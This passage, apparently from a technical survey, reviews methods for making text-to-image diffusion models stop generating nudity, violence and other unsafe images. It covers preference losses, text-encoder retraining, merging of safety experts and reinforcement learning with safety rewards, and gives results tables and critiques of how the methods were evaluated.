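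Park and colleagues apply the term only at pure noise because pure noise contains no trace of any image. If they applied it to a half-noised picture of a naked person, it would train the model to restore the nudity as the original model would, which is what the first term tries to undo. The disadvantage is that the term places no direct limit on later steps, when the details appear.

Park and colleagues tested the term by removing it, and they report the results as graphs and sample images. At a similar level of protection against nudity, training with the term preserved the model's other images much better, especially at small values of $\beta$. At the smallest values, images for harmless COCO captions became unrecognizable without the term, while the full method still produced plausible ones.

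Patel and colleagues made a similar comparison by training the same models on the same pairs with ordinary DPO and with DUO. On SD-Turbo with $\beta = 100$, DUO left 98 nudity detections, compared with 60 for DPO, but it nearly halved the change in harmless images, from an LPIPS of 0.157 to 0.084. Raising $\beta$ for DPO would also have reduced the change, but would have left far more nudity. The benefit varies between models. On DreamShaper V7 LCM, another few-step model, DPO and DUO gave nearly identical results.

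The extra term doesn't prevent all damage. When Park and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID rose only from 13.52 to 13.65 at $\beta = 500$ and to 13.59 at $\beta = 250$. For violence, FID was 13.37 at $\beta = 1{,}000$ but 18.28 at $\beta = 500$. A value of $\beta$ that is safe for one harm can therefore be too low for another. Park and colleagues got similar curves when they repeated the training with different random seeds, so the overall trade-off seems reproducible.

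### Models that need only a few steps

Many developers distill their models, which means training a fast version that makes an image in 2 to 8 steps instead of 50 to 100. Patel and colleagues found that preference training works less well on distilled models and developed a method for them called CePU (consistency-enforced preference-driven unlearning).

In an ordinary diffusion model, the noise error is a good stand-in for the error in the image. Given a noisy image $x_t$, the denoiser's noise prediction implies a guess at the clean image:

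$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Substituting the formula for $x_t$ gives

$$\lVert x_0 - \hat{x}_0\rVert^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2$$

At any given noise level, the two errors differ only by a constant factor, so reducing one reduces the other. Some distilled models calculate their output differently. Latent consistency models, for example, mix the guess with the noisy image itself:

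$$f_\theta(x_t) = c_{\text{skip}}(t)\,x_t + c_{\text{out}}(t)\,\hat{x}_0$$

Unless $c_{\text{skip}} = 0$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 1$, the constant factor disappears, and a lower noise error no longer guarantees a better image.

This can't be the whole problem, because training on the image error directly also worked poorly. Patel and colleagues' other explanation is that a fast model determines the image almost immediately and has few steps left to correct it. Its predictions of the final image therefore need to be nearly the same from every noise level. Neither the noise error nor the image error directly measures this agreement, which researchers call consistency.

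CePU measures consistency as follows:

1. Add the same noise to a training image at two nearby levels, 20 steps apart on the original 1,000-step scale.
2. Have the model guess the clean image from each version.
3. Compute the squared distance between the two guesses.

In symbols, the consistency error is

$$C_\theta(x) = \lVert f_\theta(x_t, c) - f_\theta(x_{t-20}, c)\rVert^2$$

CePU replaces the noise error in the Diffusion-DPO loss with this error. Training makes the model's predictions agree for the safe image and disagree for the unsafe one, so the model no longer converges to an unsafe image within a few steps.

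The consistency error is a rough substitute for the image error. The exact image error adds up the differences between neighboring guesses and then squares the total, while CePU squares each difference before adding. Patel and colleagues give a counterexample with two differences. The trained model's differences are +1 and −1, which cancel, so its image error is 0. The reference model's are 0 and +1, so its image error is 1. The trained model is better, but CePU's measure ranks it as worse because its squared differences add up to 2 and the reference model's add up to 1. The case for CePU therefore depends on its experimental results.

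Since CePU still rewards a gap, both consistency errors could rise together. Patel and colleagues add a retention term to guard against this:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert f_\theta(x^+_t, c_s) - f_{\text{ref}}(x^+_{t-20}, c_s)\rVert^2$$

This term keeps the model's prediction close to the original model's, given a noisy safe image and the safe prompt $c_s$. It applies at nearly every noise level, while DUO's extra term applies only at pure noise. It can cover those levels without preserving the model's ability to generate nudity because it uses only safe images.

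### What CePU achieved

Patel and colleagues compared CePU with DUO and AlignGuard, training each for 500 iterations with the same SDEdit pairs and LoRA size. This tests AlignGuard's two-term loss but not its much larger dataset or separate safety experts. The table gives total NudeNet detections on six prompt sets and the change in images for 1,000 harmless prompts. The second model is DreamShaper V8 LCM.

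| Method | $\beta$ | SD-Turbo, detections | SD-Turbo, LPIPS | DreamShaper V8, detections | DreamShaper V8, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | – | 876 | 0 | 3,120 | 0 |
| DUO | 100 | 98 | 0.084 | 301 | 0.054 |
| AlignGuard | 100 | 16 | 0.137 | 217 | 0.101 |
| CePU | 500 | 6 | 0.079 | 130 | 0.083 |
| CePU | 1,000 | 66 | 0.040 | 225 | 0.035 |

The paper's main comparison uses the first CePU row. On DreamShaper V8, CePU has fewer detections than DUO in that row but changes harmless images more, so the row doesn't show which method is better. The second row, with $\beta = 1{,}000$, favors CePU, which beat DUO on both measures and matched AlignGuard's detections with about a third of the change to harmless images.

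CePU's lead was smaller on DreamShaper V7. At $\beta = 500$ it left 202 detections, compared with 302 for DUO and 255 for AlignGuard, and its LPIPS was slightly lower than either's. PSO, an older preference method for few-step models, was nearly as good as CePU. It left 120 detections with an LPIPS of 0.065, while CePU at $\beta = 250$ left 114 with an LPIPS of 0.060.

Patel and colleagues also trained DreamShaper V8 to stop drawing the actress Angelina Jolie. They used a celebrity detector to see whether she still appeared in 64 test images, and whether four other celebrities remained recognizable in theirs:

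| Method | $\beta$ | Jolie recognized | Others recognized | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | – | 60.9% | 68.0% | 0 |
| DUO | 250 | 0% | 26.2% | 0.035 |
| AlignGuard | 250 | 0% | 32.8% | 0.060 |
| AlignGuard | 500 | 20.3% | 61.3% | 0.017 |
| CePU | 1,000 | 0% | 55.1% | 0.029 |

None of the training pairs showed the other four people, so any drop in their recognition is a side effect of removing Jolie. DUO removed her but also made the others much less recognizable. AlignGuard either did the same or failed to remove her completely, depending on $\beta$. CePU removed her completely and kept most of the others. CePU and DUO have similar LPIPS scores, so LPIPS would not have revealed the difference between them. It measures changes in pictures of unnamed people, which is a poor indicator of whether a named person still looks right.

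The result was less clear on DreamShaper V7. At $\beta = 1{,}000$, CePU reduced Jolie's recognition rate from 79.7% to 18.8%, but the others' rate also fell, from 69.1% to 49.6%. AlignGuard at $\beta = 250$ kept the others' rate higher, at 54.3%, but Jolie was still recognizable in 34.4% of her images.

Training with CePU took about 15 minutes on one A5000 graphics card. Patel and colleagues also tried making the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 safe first and then distilling it again, but the distillation alone took 24 hours on four such cards. Both methods worked about equally well, reducing nudity detections on I2P from about 290 to 20 with redistillation and 19 with CePU. The time saved comes from skipping distillation, since DUO and AlignGuard also needed no more than 15 minutes on the fast models. The experiments covered nudity, celebrities and objects such as churches, so it is unknown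 how well CePU works for violence or hate.

### Signs to watch during training

The loss can't show whether the model has gotten worse on the safe image, so developers should log the errors on the safe and unsafe images separately, each relative to the reference model. *Reg-DPO* (2025), a method for video models, tracks the change in error on the preferred sample as the "Win Gap", which should be negative. The errors vary a lot with the noise and the noise level, so it helps to measure them on a fixed set of held-out pairs, with the same noise each time.

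| Error on safe images | Error on unsafe images | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Training is working as intended |
| Rises | Rises | The model is getting worse at both |
| Falls | Falls | The model is getting better at both, including the unsafe images |
| Rises | Falls | The labels or a sign in the code may be reversed |

For Diffusion-SDPO, Fu and colleagues suggest raising $\mu$ if the error on preferred images drifts upward or oscillates, and lowering it in small steps if that error is stable but the gap stops growing. With other losses, a developer can raise $\beta$ or return to an earlier checkpoint.

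Held-out pairs resemble the training data, so they reveal little about how training affects unrelated subjects, such as bridges or dogs. To check for these effects, developers can give the original model and the model being trained the same harmless prompts and starting noise at regular intervals, then measure the LPIPS distance between their images. A sudden jump means that training has begun to alter unrelated content. The prompts should include harmless subjects similar to the harmful ones, such as people in swimwear when the training targets nudity, because these are the most likely to change.

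LPIPS measures how much an image has changed but not whether it has become worse, so someone should also look at the samples. Washed-out or oversaturated colors, smeared textures and repetitive backgrounds are reasons to stop, even if the detectors flag fewer images, because detectors rarely flag a ruined picture. For a distilled model, the samples matter more than the logged noise errors, and developers should generate them with the same small number of steps users will run.

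## Choosing which part of the model to train

A developer can apply safety training to the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, or to the denoiser, which uses those vectors to generate the image. In the denoiser, the developer can train one LoRA on all categories of harm, or a separate safety expert for each category and then merge the experts. The choice affects what the model unlearns and how easily a user can undo the training.

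### Redirecting unsafe prompts in the text encoder

The encoder turns a prompt into vectors called an embedding. If it gives "a man stabs another man in a kitchen" nearly the same embedding as "two men cook in a kitchen", the denoiser will draw the cooking scene without any change to its weights.

Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, trained CLIP to do this. Let $\tau$ be the encoder in training, $\tau_0$ a frozen copy of the original, $c_u$ an unsafe prompt and $c_s$ its safe version. The core of their loss is

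$$L = -\cos\big(\tau(c_u), \tau_0(c_s)\big) - \cos\big(\tau(c_s), \tau_0(c_s)\big)$$

where the cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction. Minimizing the loss moves the unsafe prompt to where the original encoder puts its safe version, and keeps the safe prompt in place. Two contrastive terms also pull each caption towards the safe image of its scene and away from the other images in the batch.

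Each of the 165,000 training examples contains a safe caption and its photograph from COCO, an unsafe rewrite of the caption, and an image generated from the rewrite. The new encoder reduced Stable Diffusion 1.4's IP from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P and from 26.2% to 3.6% on the dataset's own test prompts. As with AlignGuard, the gains from training on machine-written prompts carried over only partly to prompts written by people.

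*SafeText* has no safe target. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, used 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from the website Civitai, with no pairing between them. With their chosen settings, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tau(c_s) - \tau_0(c_s)\rVert + 0.2\;\mathbb{E}\,\big|\cos\big(\tau(c_u), \tau_0(c_u)\big)\big|$$

The second part is smallest when an unsafe prompt's new embedding is at right angles to its old one. Hu and colleagues targeted the embedding's direction because it affects nudity more than its length does. When they changed embeddings by the same fixed amount, rotating them removed 99.3% of the detected nudity, while lengthening them removed 35.7%.

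With the trained encoder, NudeNet detected about 99% fewer nude body parts on each of four prompt sets. The encoder also changed harmless images less than six other methods did, with an LPIPS of about 0.21, compared with at least 0.50 for the others. However, the loss doesn't specify where the encoder should map an unsafe prompt, so the image may have little to do with the request. NudeNet can't detect that problem, and the tests covered only nudity.

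DES (Distorting Embedding Space), introduced in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025), does use a target. According to *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), DES moves unsafe embeddings towards a distant safe anchor and removes the direction that represents the unwanted concept. It also keeps each harmless prompt close to its original embedding. In later tests by the ShieldCLIP team, DES reduced IP on I2P from 38.1% to 3.9%.

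### Labelling the caption and the image separately

Safe-CLIP treats every generated caption and image as unsafe, but many are harmless. A caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office, and a harmless caption about an operating room may produce a disturbing picture of surgery. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new dataset of 195,000 sets, with the generated caption and image labelled separately. Both were unsafe in only 52.3% of cases. One was safe and the other unsafe in 38.9%, and both were safe in 8.8%.

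For a generated caption $c$ whose original safe version is $c_s$, the main part of the loss depends on the label:

$$L_{\text{text}} = \begin{cases} -\cos\big(\tau(c), \tau_0(c)\big) & \text{if } c \text{ is safe} \\ -\cos\big(\tau(c), \tau_0(c_s)\big) & \text{if } c \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

Training keeps the embeddings of safe captions in place and moves those of unsafe captions to the embeddings of their safe versions. It treats images the same way. If only the caption or only the image is unsafe, a contrastive term moves the unsafe one towards the safe one. If both are unsafe, another contrastive term keeps them matched as they move. Removing the contrastive terms and training with cosine terms alone worsened FID from 17.8 to 80.3.

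ShieldCLIP reduced IP on I2P from 38.1% to 3.5%. To find out why it beat Safe-CLIP, the researchers trained both methods on both datasets:

| Loss | IP on I2P, old dataset | IP on I2P, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8% | 8.1% |
| ShieldCLIP | 7.4% | 3.5% |

Either change alone cut the rate by about two-thirds. The researchers had used Q16 and NudeNet both to label the images and to get these results, so they repeated the test with LlavaGuard. It flagged 1.8% of ShieldCLIP's images, compared with 24.8% of the untreated model's.

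None of these four methods trains the encoder on preference pairs. Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP use supervised pairs, with the safe caption's original embedding as the target for the unsafe caption. DES also trains towards a chosen target, and SafeText uses unpaired prompts. Only Safe-CLIP uses DPO, to train the language model that writes the unsafe captions for its dataset. In that training, the preferred caption is the one that is more unsafe and closer in meaning to the original.

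Supervised targets avoid a problem with Diffusion-DPO, whose loss can keep falling as the model gets worse at denoising both images. A cosine loss is lowest when the unsafe prompt reaches its target, and moving the prompt further raises the loss.

### How training the encoder compares with training the denoiser

Poppi and colleagues also compared ShieldCLIP with AlignGuard, which trains the denoiser. (They use AlignGuard's earlier name, SafetyDPO.)

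| Method | Part trained | IP on I2P, SD 1.4 | IP on I2P, SDXL | FID, SD 1.4 | FID, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.1% | 33.6% | 14.7 | 13.0 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 21.8% | 8.2% | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| DES | Text encoder | 3.9% | 16.3% | – | – |
| ShieldCLIP | Text encoder | 3.5% | 4.6% | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| AlignGuard | Denoiser | 11.4% | 8.7% | 20.9 | 22.3 |

ShieldCLIP was safer than AlignGuard on both models and damaged FID less. When twenty people compared the two methods' images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or XL, ShieldCLIP received about 90% of the preferences for safety and 78% for preserving the harmless content of the prompt. But those prompts came from ShieldCLIP's own dataset, and ShieldCLIP trained on 179,000 examples, compared with AlignGuard's 15,690 pairs. The comparison therefore can't establish that the encoder is the better place to train, although it shows that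 an encoder method can work very well.

DES did much worse on Stable Diffusion XL, which has two text encoders. For one of these encoders, DES's developers had released only a version trained against sexual content. Developers who choose this approach have to train every encoder the generator uses.

Training the encoder can take little compute. SafeText needs no images and never runs the denoiser during training. ShieldCLIP needs more compute because it also trains on images, and it used eight A100 GPUs for the smaller of its two encoders. A trained encoder can also work with several generators, as long as they were built on the same version of CLIP.

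Whether leaving the denoiser untouched protects harmless images depends on the loss. AdvUnlearn, one of the methods that Hu and colleagues tested, also trains only the text encoder, yet its LPIPS on harmless prompts was between 0.51 and 0.67. Its loss depends on the denoiser's noise predictions, whereas SafeText's loss directly limits how far the embeddings of safe prompts can move. Training the encoder can also push the embeddings of harmless prompts closer together, which makes details such as object counts less reliable.

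The main objection to methods that work through the text is that the denoiser can still generate harmful images. Park and colleagues argue that these methods keep the model from interpreting an unsafe prompt correctly but leave the visual concept in the model. Any other wording that produces the original embedding will bring the harmful images back. An image-to-image request that starts from an unsafe picture and an empty prompt might also bring them back.

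The encoder is also easy to replace. Safe-CLIP was designed to keep its embeddings compatible with those of the original CLIP encoder so that anyone could install it in an existing generator without retraining. That compatibility also lets users switch back to the original encoder, which is free to download.

ShieldCLIP's approach suits a company that runs its own service, because the company controls which encoder it loads. A developer who publishes the weights should train the denoiser and can also train the encoder, but the benefits may overlap. When Poppi and colleagues combined Safe-CLIP with the inference-time guidance of Schramowski and colleagues, IP on I2P fell from 25.6% to 19.8% at the weak guidance setting, but only from 13.5% to 13.0% at the strong one.

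### Which layers of the denoiser to train

Even a denoiser update can change little more than how the model processes the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt enters the denoiser through cross-attention layers, where each region of the image takes in information from the words most relevant to it. If these layers are trainable, training can reduce the loss by making the model ignore the word "naked" while leaving its ability to draw nudity intact. Another word, or a nonsense string with a similar embedding, could still produce nudity.

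Park and colleagues left the cross-attention layers untrained in DUO to make the unlearning depend less on the prompt. Training therefore has to change the layers that process the image itself. Some concept-erasure methods, such as UCE, instead edit only the cross-attention weights. Park and colleagues don't report a version of DUO with the cross-attention layers trained, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

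The rule is also hard to apply to newer models. Stable Diffusion 3 has no separate cross-attention layers to leave out, because its transformer processes text and image together in shared attention layers. Park and colleagues successfully used DUO on this model, but they don't specify which layers they trained.

For violence, they found that a single LoRA worked poorly because the category is so varied. A picture can be violent because of a wound, a weapon or a frightened face, whereas nudity always involves bare skin. They therefore trained a separate LoRA on each of four violence concepts (blood, suffering, gun and horror) and merged them, which made training more stable.

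### Merging safety experts

Liu and colleagues had a similar problem on a larger scale. AlignGuard's performance dropped as they added more concepts. They attribute the drop to how much safety depends on context. They trained one expert for each of seven categories. Training each expert took about 2 hours on one GPU for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 18 hours for XL, so all seven took about 14 and 126 GPU-hours, respectively.

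Running seven experts separately would make generation slower, and loading them all at once can make them interfere with each other. If one expert raises a value by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.4, the two changes cancel. Liu and colleagues developed Co-Merge to build a single LoRA out of parts of all the experts. It treats each LoRA as a small network of neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation, and works as follows:

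1. Sample unsafe prompts evenly from all the categories.
2. Run each prompt through the model once with each expert loaded, and record every neuron's activation.
3. For each prompt and each neuron position, give one point to the expert with the largest activation, ignoring the sign.
4. For each position, copy the neuron from the expert with the most points.

As an invented example, take three experts with four neurons each, and six prompts, two per category. On the prompt about a stabbing, neuron 1 has an activation of −0.9 in the violence expert, 0.2 in the sexual expert and 0.4 in the hate expert. The violence expert gets the point, because 0.9 is the largest absolute value. After all six prompts, the points might be:

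| Neuron | Violence expert | Sexual expert | Hate expert | Merged LoRA copies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Violence |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Sexual |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Hate |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Violence |

The merged LoRA has four neurons, the same size as each expert, so generation takes no more computation than with a single expert. Because Co-Merge copies neurons instead of averaging them, opposite changes don't cancel. The support for the method is empirical, since a large activation does not prove that a neuron makes images safer, and neurons that trained together in one expert may work less well apart.

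### What the merged experts achieved

The table gives IP on the CoProV2 test prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Category | Untreated | Category's own expert | Best single expert | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 (hate) | 0.06 |
| Harassment | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.14 (illegal activity) | 0.06 |
| Violence | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.16 (violence) | 0.09 |
| Self-harm | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 (hate) | 0.07 |
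| Sexual | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.11 (hate) | 0.07 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.16 (harassment) | 0.08 |
| Illegal activity | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.11 (hate) | 0.04 |

The merged LoRA averaged 0.07, while the best single expert, the one for hate, averaged 0.14. The merged LoRA also beat each expert in that expert's own category.

Liu and colleagues also trained one LoRA on all seven categories together. The paper reports its average score as 0.16, but its category scores average about 0.20. A weighted average can't explain the gap, because only the lowest score is as low as 0.16. At 0.20, the single LoRA did worse than five of the seven experts, which makes the case for splitting the training stronger than it would be at 0.16.

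However, some of the advantage may come from extra training. Each expert trained for 2,000 steps, and it is unclear from the paper whether the single LoRA trained for as many steps as the seven experts combined. Co-Merge also selects the neurons with the largest activations, so the merged LoRA probably changes the model more than any one expert does. Strengthening a single expert's update by a similar amount would test how much of the improvement comes from combining categories.

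Raising the LoRA rank from 4 to 8 also lowered IP, from 0.07 to 0.03, but worsened FID from 70.96 to 73.42. Raising it to 16 did not lower IP further and worsened FID to 77.67.

Liu and colleagues compared Co-Merge with four existing ways to merge models. Model Soups averages the experts' weights, and Task Vectors adds up the changes each expert made to the base model's weights. TIES discards small changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should rise or fall. Git Re-Basin reorders neurons so that similar ones line up before averaging the weights.

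| Merging method | IP | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Git Re-Basin | 0.30 | 69.98 | 33.40 |
| Task Vectors | 0.25 | 179.60 | 4.80 |
| Model Soups | 0.14 | 69.83 | 33.40 |
| TIES | 0.09 | 79.79 | 28.85 |
| Co-Merge | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

Co-Merge leads only on IP, although the paper concludes that it consistently outperforms the others. Model Soups and Git Re-Basin have better FID and CLIPScore than Co-Merge. Model Soups is a serious alternative because it removes most of the flagged images with almost no loss of quality and needs no prompts for merging. Task Vectors ruined the model, perhaps because adding seven full updates changed the weights far too much. Developers usually scale down the sum of the updates.

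The best result may be from Co-Merge with 50 prompts, rather than the 100 used in the main comparison. With 50, it had an IP of 0.08, an FID of 70.48 and a CLIPScore of 33.34, nearly matching Model Soups on quality with a much lower IP. Ten prompts worked about as well. These differences are small, though, and AlignGuard's results may vary between training runs by more than the gap between Co-Merge and Model Soups.

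### Adding a category later

Every expert lowered IP in every category, but only the hate and violence experts lowered it more in their own category than any other single expert did. To explain the effects across categories, Liu and colleagues point to shared visual features, such as blood, and to sexual slurs in prompts about hate. The slurs may be why the hate expert worked so well on sexual content.

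The safe images may be another cause. Because CoProV2's safe prompts are very positive in every category, all seven experts may have learned the same general shift toward cheerful scenes, which would reduce every kind of harm. To test this, a developer could apply one expert to harmless but gloomy prompts, such as a funeral in the rain, and see whether the images become more cheerful.

Either explanation means a new category may need less work than it seems. A developer should first test the merged model on the new prompts, because it may already handle them. Images of animal cruelty share blood and wounds with the existing categories, so the current experts probably help with them. The experts are less likely to help with deceptive images, which may contain nothing that looks violent or sexual.

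If the new category needs its own expert, the developer can train that one alone and run Co-Merge again on all eight. This requires keeping the original model, the seven separate experts and some prompts from each category, since the merged LoRA leaves out the neurons that Co-Merge did not select. With a single LoRA for all categories, the developer would have to train again on the old and new data together, or risk weakening the earlier protection.

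Merging in a new expert later can weaken it too. Each position holds only one neuron, so every neuron copied from the new expert replaces one that served the old categories. Liu and colleagues merged all seven experts at once and did not test adding an eighth, so a developer who adds one should measure IP again for every category.

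## Using safety scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

The preference methods described so far use images made before training began, which become less useful as the model changes. For example, a pair with an obvious stabbing teaches the model little once it no longer generates such scenes. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates new images throughout training, and a scorer rates each one.

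### From one score to an update for every step

Lamba and colleagues describe each denoising step as a decision, with a reward only for the finished image. Each decision is partly random, because the model computes an average next image $\mu_\theta$ and then draws the actual one from a Gaussian around it. The log-probability of a step is therefore

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

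Training adjusts the probability of each denoising step, which is easy to compute, because the probability of a finished image is impractical to compute. The sampler must add fresh noise during training, since without it each step has only one possible result and there is no probability to adjust.

The policy gradient raises the probability of steps that led to a high reward:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0, c)\sum_{t} \nabla \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

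Every denoising step gets the same reward. If an image of two men in a kitchen scores badly because of a knife, the update also discourages the steps that drew the tiles. This should average out over many images, since high-scoring images contain tiles too. The update doesn't require the reward's gradient, so the scorer can be any system that returns a number, including a commercial service that doesn't disclose how it works.

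Generating images is slow, so developers use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the images come from a slightly outdated model, and the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

corrects for this. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also clips the ratio and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

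The advantage $A$ measures how much better the image scored than expected. When $A$ is positive, raising the ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ does not increase the objective any further, and when $A$ is negative, lowering the ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ does not either.

*SafeDiffusion-R1* sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 for stability. A small value makes sense for diffusion models because the ratios of successive steps multiply. Over 40 steps, a ratio of 1.2 per step would make the whole path about 1,470 times as likely, while a ratio of 1.0001 would make it only 0.4% more likely.

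### Comparing images within a group

PPO normally trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language models, instead generates several images for the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of image $k$ is

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s + \delta}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. As an invented example, suppose the model draws four images of the kitchen stabbing:

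| Image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open wound | 0.06 | −0.11 | −1.29 |
| A raised knife | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.59 |
| Two men arguing | 0.22 | +0.05 | +0.59 |
| Two men cooking | 0.28 | +0.11 | +1.29 |

The mean is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.085. Training makes the steps that produced the lower two images in the table more likely and those that produced the upper two less likely.

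Dividing by the standard deviation puts the rewards for different prompts on the same scale. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, images for harmless prompts received rewards of about 0.25 to 0.30, while explicit images received less than 0.08. Without this adjustment, unsafe prompts would dominate training and the model would overcorrect.

The adjustment can also magnify trivial differences. If all four images show the wound and receive rewards of 0.060, 0.061, 0.062 and 0.063, the advantages still run from −1.34 to +1.34, so the model learns from differences that mean almost nothing. A group is more informative if at least one image is clearly safer than the rest. If 10% of a model's images for a prompt are safe, a group of 4 has a 34% chance of containing at least one safe image, while a group of 16 has an 81% chance. *SafeDiffusion-R1* uses groups of 16 in its main experiments. The best prompts for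 this method therefore differ from the best prompts for building pairs, because a prompt that produces harm every time gives the model little to compare.

Most methods also subtract a KL penalty to limit drift, as in the objective from which DPO derives its loss. *SafeDiffusion-R1* gives this penalty a weight of 0.5 and estimates the divergence as $(\rho - 1) - \log \rho$, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The main text describes a comparison with the previous iteration's model, but the supplement mentions a reference model. Penalizing only the change in each iteration would still let the model drift far from the original over hundreds of iterations.

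### What can serve as the score

A detector such as NudeNet is the simplest scorer. Its yes-or-no output is a poor reward for GRPO, because if it flags every image in a group, all the advantages are zero. Its confidence scores work better, since they can distinguish a very explicit image from a borderline one.

A vision-language model can judge more kinds of harm and rate several qualities at once. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a reward model trained on such ratings, including ratings for harmlessness. When the researchers trained it without the harmlessness ratings, the share of images from unsafe prompts that were flagged rose from 4.4% to 20.2%. The detector that flagged them is built into a software library for diffusion models and is apparently the same inaccurate checker that comes with Stable Diffusion.

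Having a large vision-language model judge every image is slow and expensive when training generates many thousands of them. A developer can instead have the large model judge a fixed set of images once, then train a small, fast cost model to reproduce its judgments. Ruan and colleagues trained such a cost model for LibraAlign and used its costs to label preference pairs, but it could also supply a safety reward.

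### How LibraAlign's cost model works

Ruan and colleagues built their cost model from LibraAlign's coarse pairs, each of which contains at least one harmful image:

1. GPT-4o compared the images in each pair, using a rubric with four levels of severity, and chose the more harmful one. It had to choose even when both images were at the same level.
2. Each image also received a sign $S$, which is +1 if it is harmful and −1 if it is safe.
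3. They trained the model, which builds on CLIP's image encoder, to turn each image $x$ into a single cost $C(x)$.

If $x_h$ is the more harmful image and $x_l$ the less harmful one, the ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log\sigma\big(C(x_h) - C(x_l)\big) - \eta\left[\log\sigma\big(S_h C(x_h)\big) + \log\sigma\big(S_l C(x_l)\big)\right]$$

The first part gives the more harmful image the higher cost. The part in brackets, with weight $\eta$, pushes harmful images above zero and safe images below it. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\eta$, which would reward the wrong signs and is probably a slip.)

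This loss says little about where a safe image should end up. A picture of two men cooking has the correct sign and ranks below any stabbing whether its cost is −3 or −9. With this loss alone, Ruan and colleagues found that the costs of safe images varied too much. The penalty they added to keep those costs close together is an anchoring loss for pairs of safe images:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \big(C(x_h) - \mu\big)^2 + \big(C(x_l) - \mu\big)^2$$

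Here $\mu$ is the average cost of a large pool of verified safe images, and the loss pulls the costs of all safe images towards it. The paper's description of the training pairs doesn't mention any in which both images are safe, so it is unclear which pairs this loss used.

Anchoring would also help in reinforcement learning, but only if the reward includes a quality score. Small cost differences between safe images would then hardly affect the ranking. If the reward were the cost alone, GRPO would enlarge those differences again by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

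Images that untreated Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from a set of explicit sexual prompts had an average cost of +0.50, and detectors flagged 57% of them. For I2P prompts, the average cost was −4.21, and detectors flagged 35% of the images.

The cost model also inherits GPT-4o's mistakes, which were common when Helbling and colleagues had it classify single images. Choosing the worse of two images may be easier, but GPT-4o probably still makes many errors when it has to choose between images of similar severity.

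### An early case: ShieldDiff

Han, Mohamed and Li (2024), in *ShieldDiff*, trained a generator to avoid nudity with a reward that combines a nudity score and a CLIP score. According to a July 2024 preprint of the paper, they trained a LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO, an early policy-gradient method, using four V100 GPUs. The nudity score came from NudeNet and weighted body parts differently. The CLIP score rewarded images that matched the prompt, and without it, the model lost some image quality and followed prompts less well.

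After training, NudeNet detected no nudity in 97.8% of the images generated from I2P's 931 sexual prompts. The preprint calls this figure the "nudity removal rate", but it doesn't measure how much training reduced nudity, because many of these prompts produce clean images even without training. NudeNet also supplied the training reward, so this test can't reveal nudity that NudeNet misses.

The July preprint compares the method mainly with two others and says it surpasses the state of the art. The abstract of the October version calls the method's performance against five methods "competitive".

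The two parts of the reward conflict on unsafe prompts. If the prompt asks for a naked woman in a forest, the image that matches it best shows a naked woman, so the CLIP score rewards the content that the nudity score penalizes. The result depends on how the developer weights the two scores.

### SafeDiffusion-R1

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (May 2026) addresses this conflict by changing the text that the image has to match. It scores images with HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences between images. The ordinary reward, the similarity $z_x \cdot z_c$ between the image's vector and the prompt's vector, would train the model to draw harmful prompts more faithfully.

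The researchers first define a safety direction in the vector space. They average the vectors of five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", subtract the average of three phrases describing sexual content, and scale the result to length 1. They then add a multiple of this direction, $v$, to the prompt's vector:

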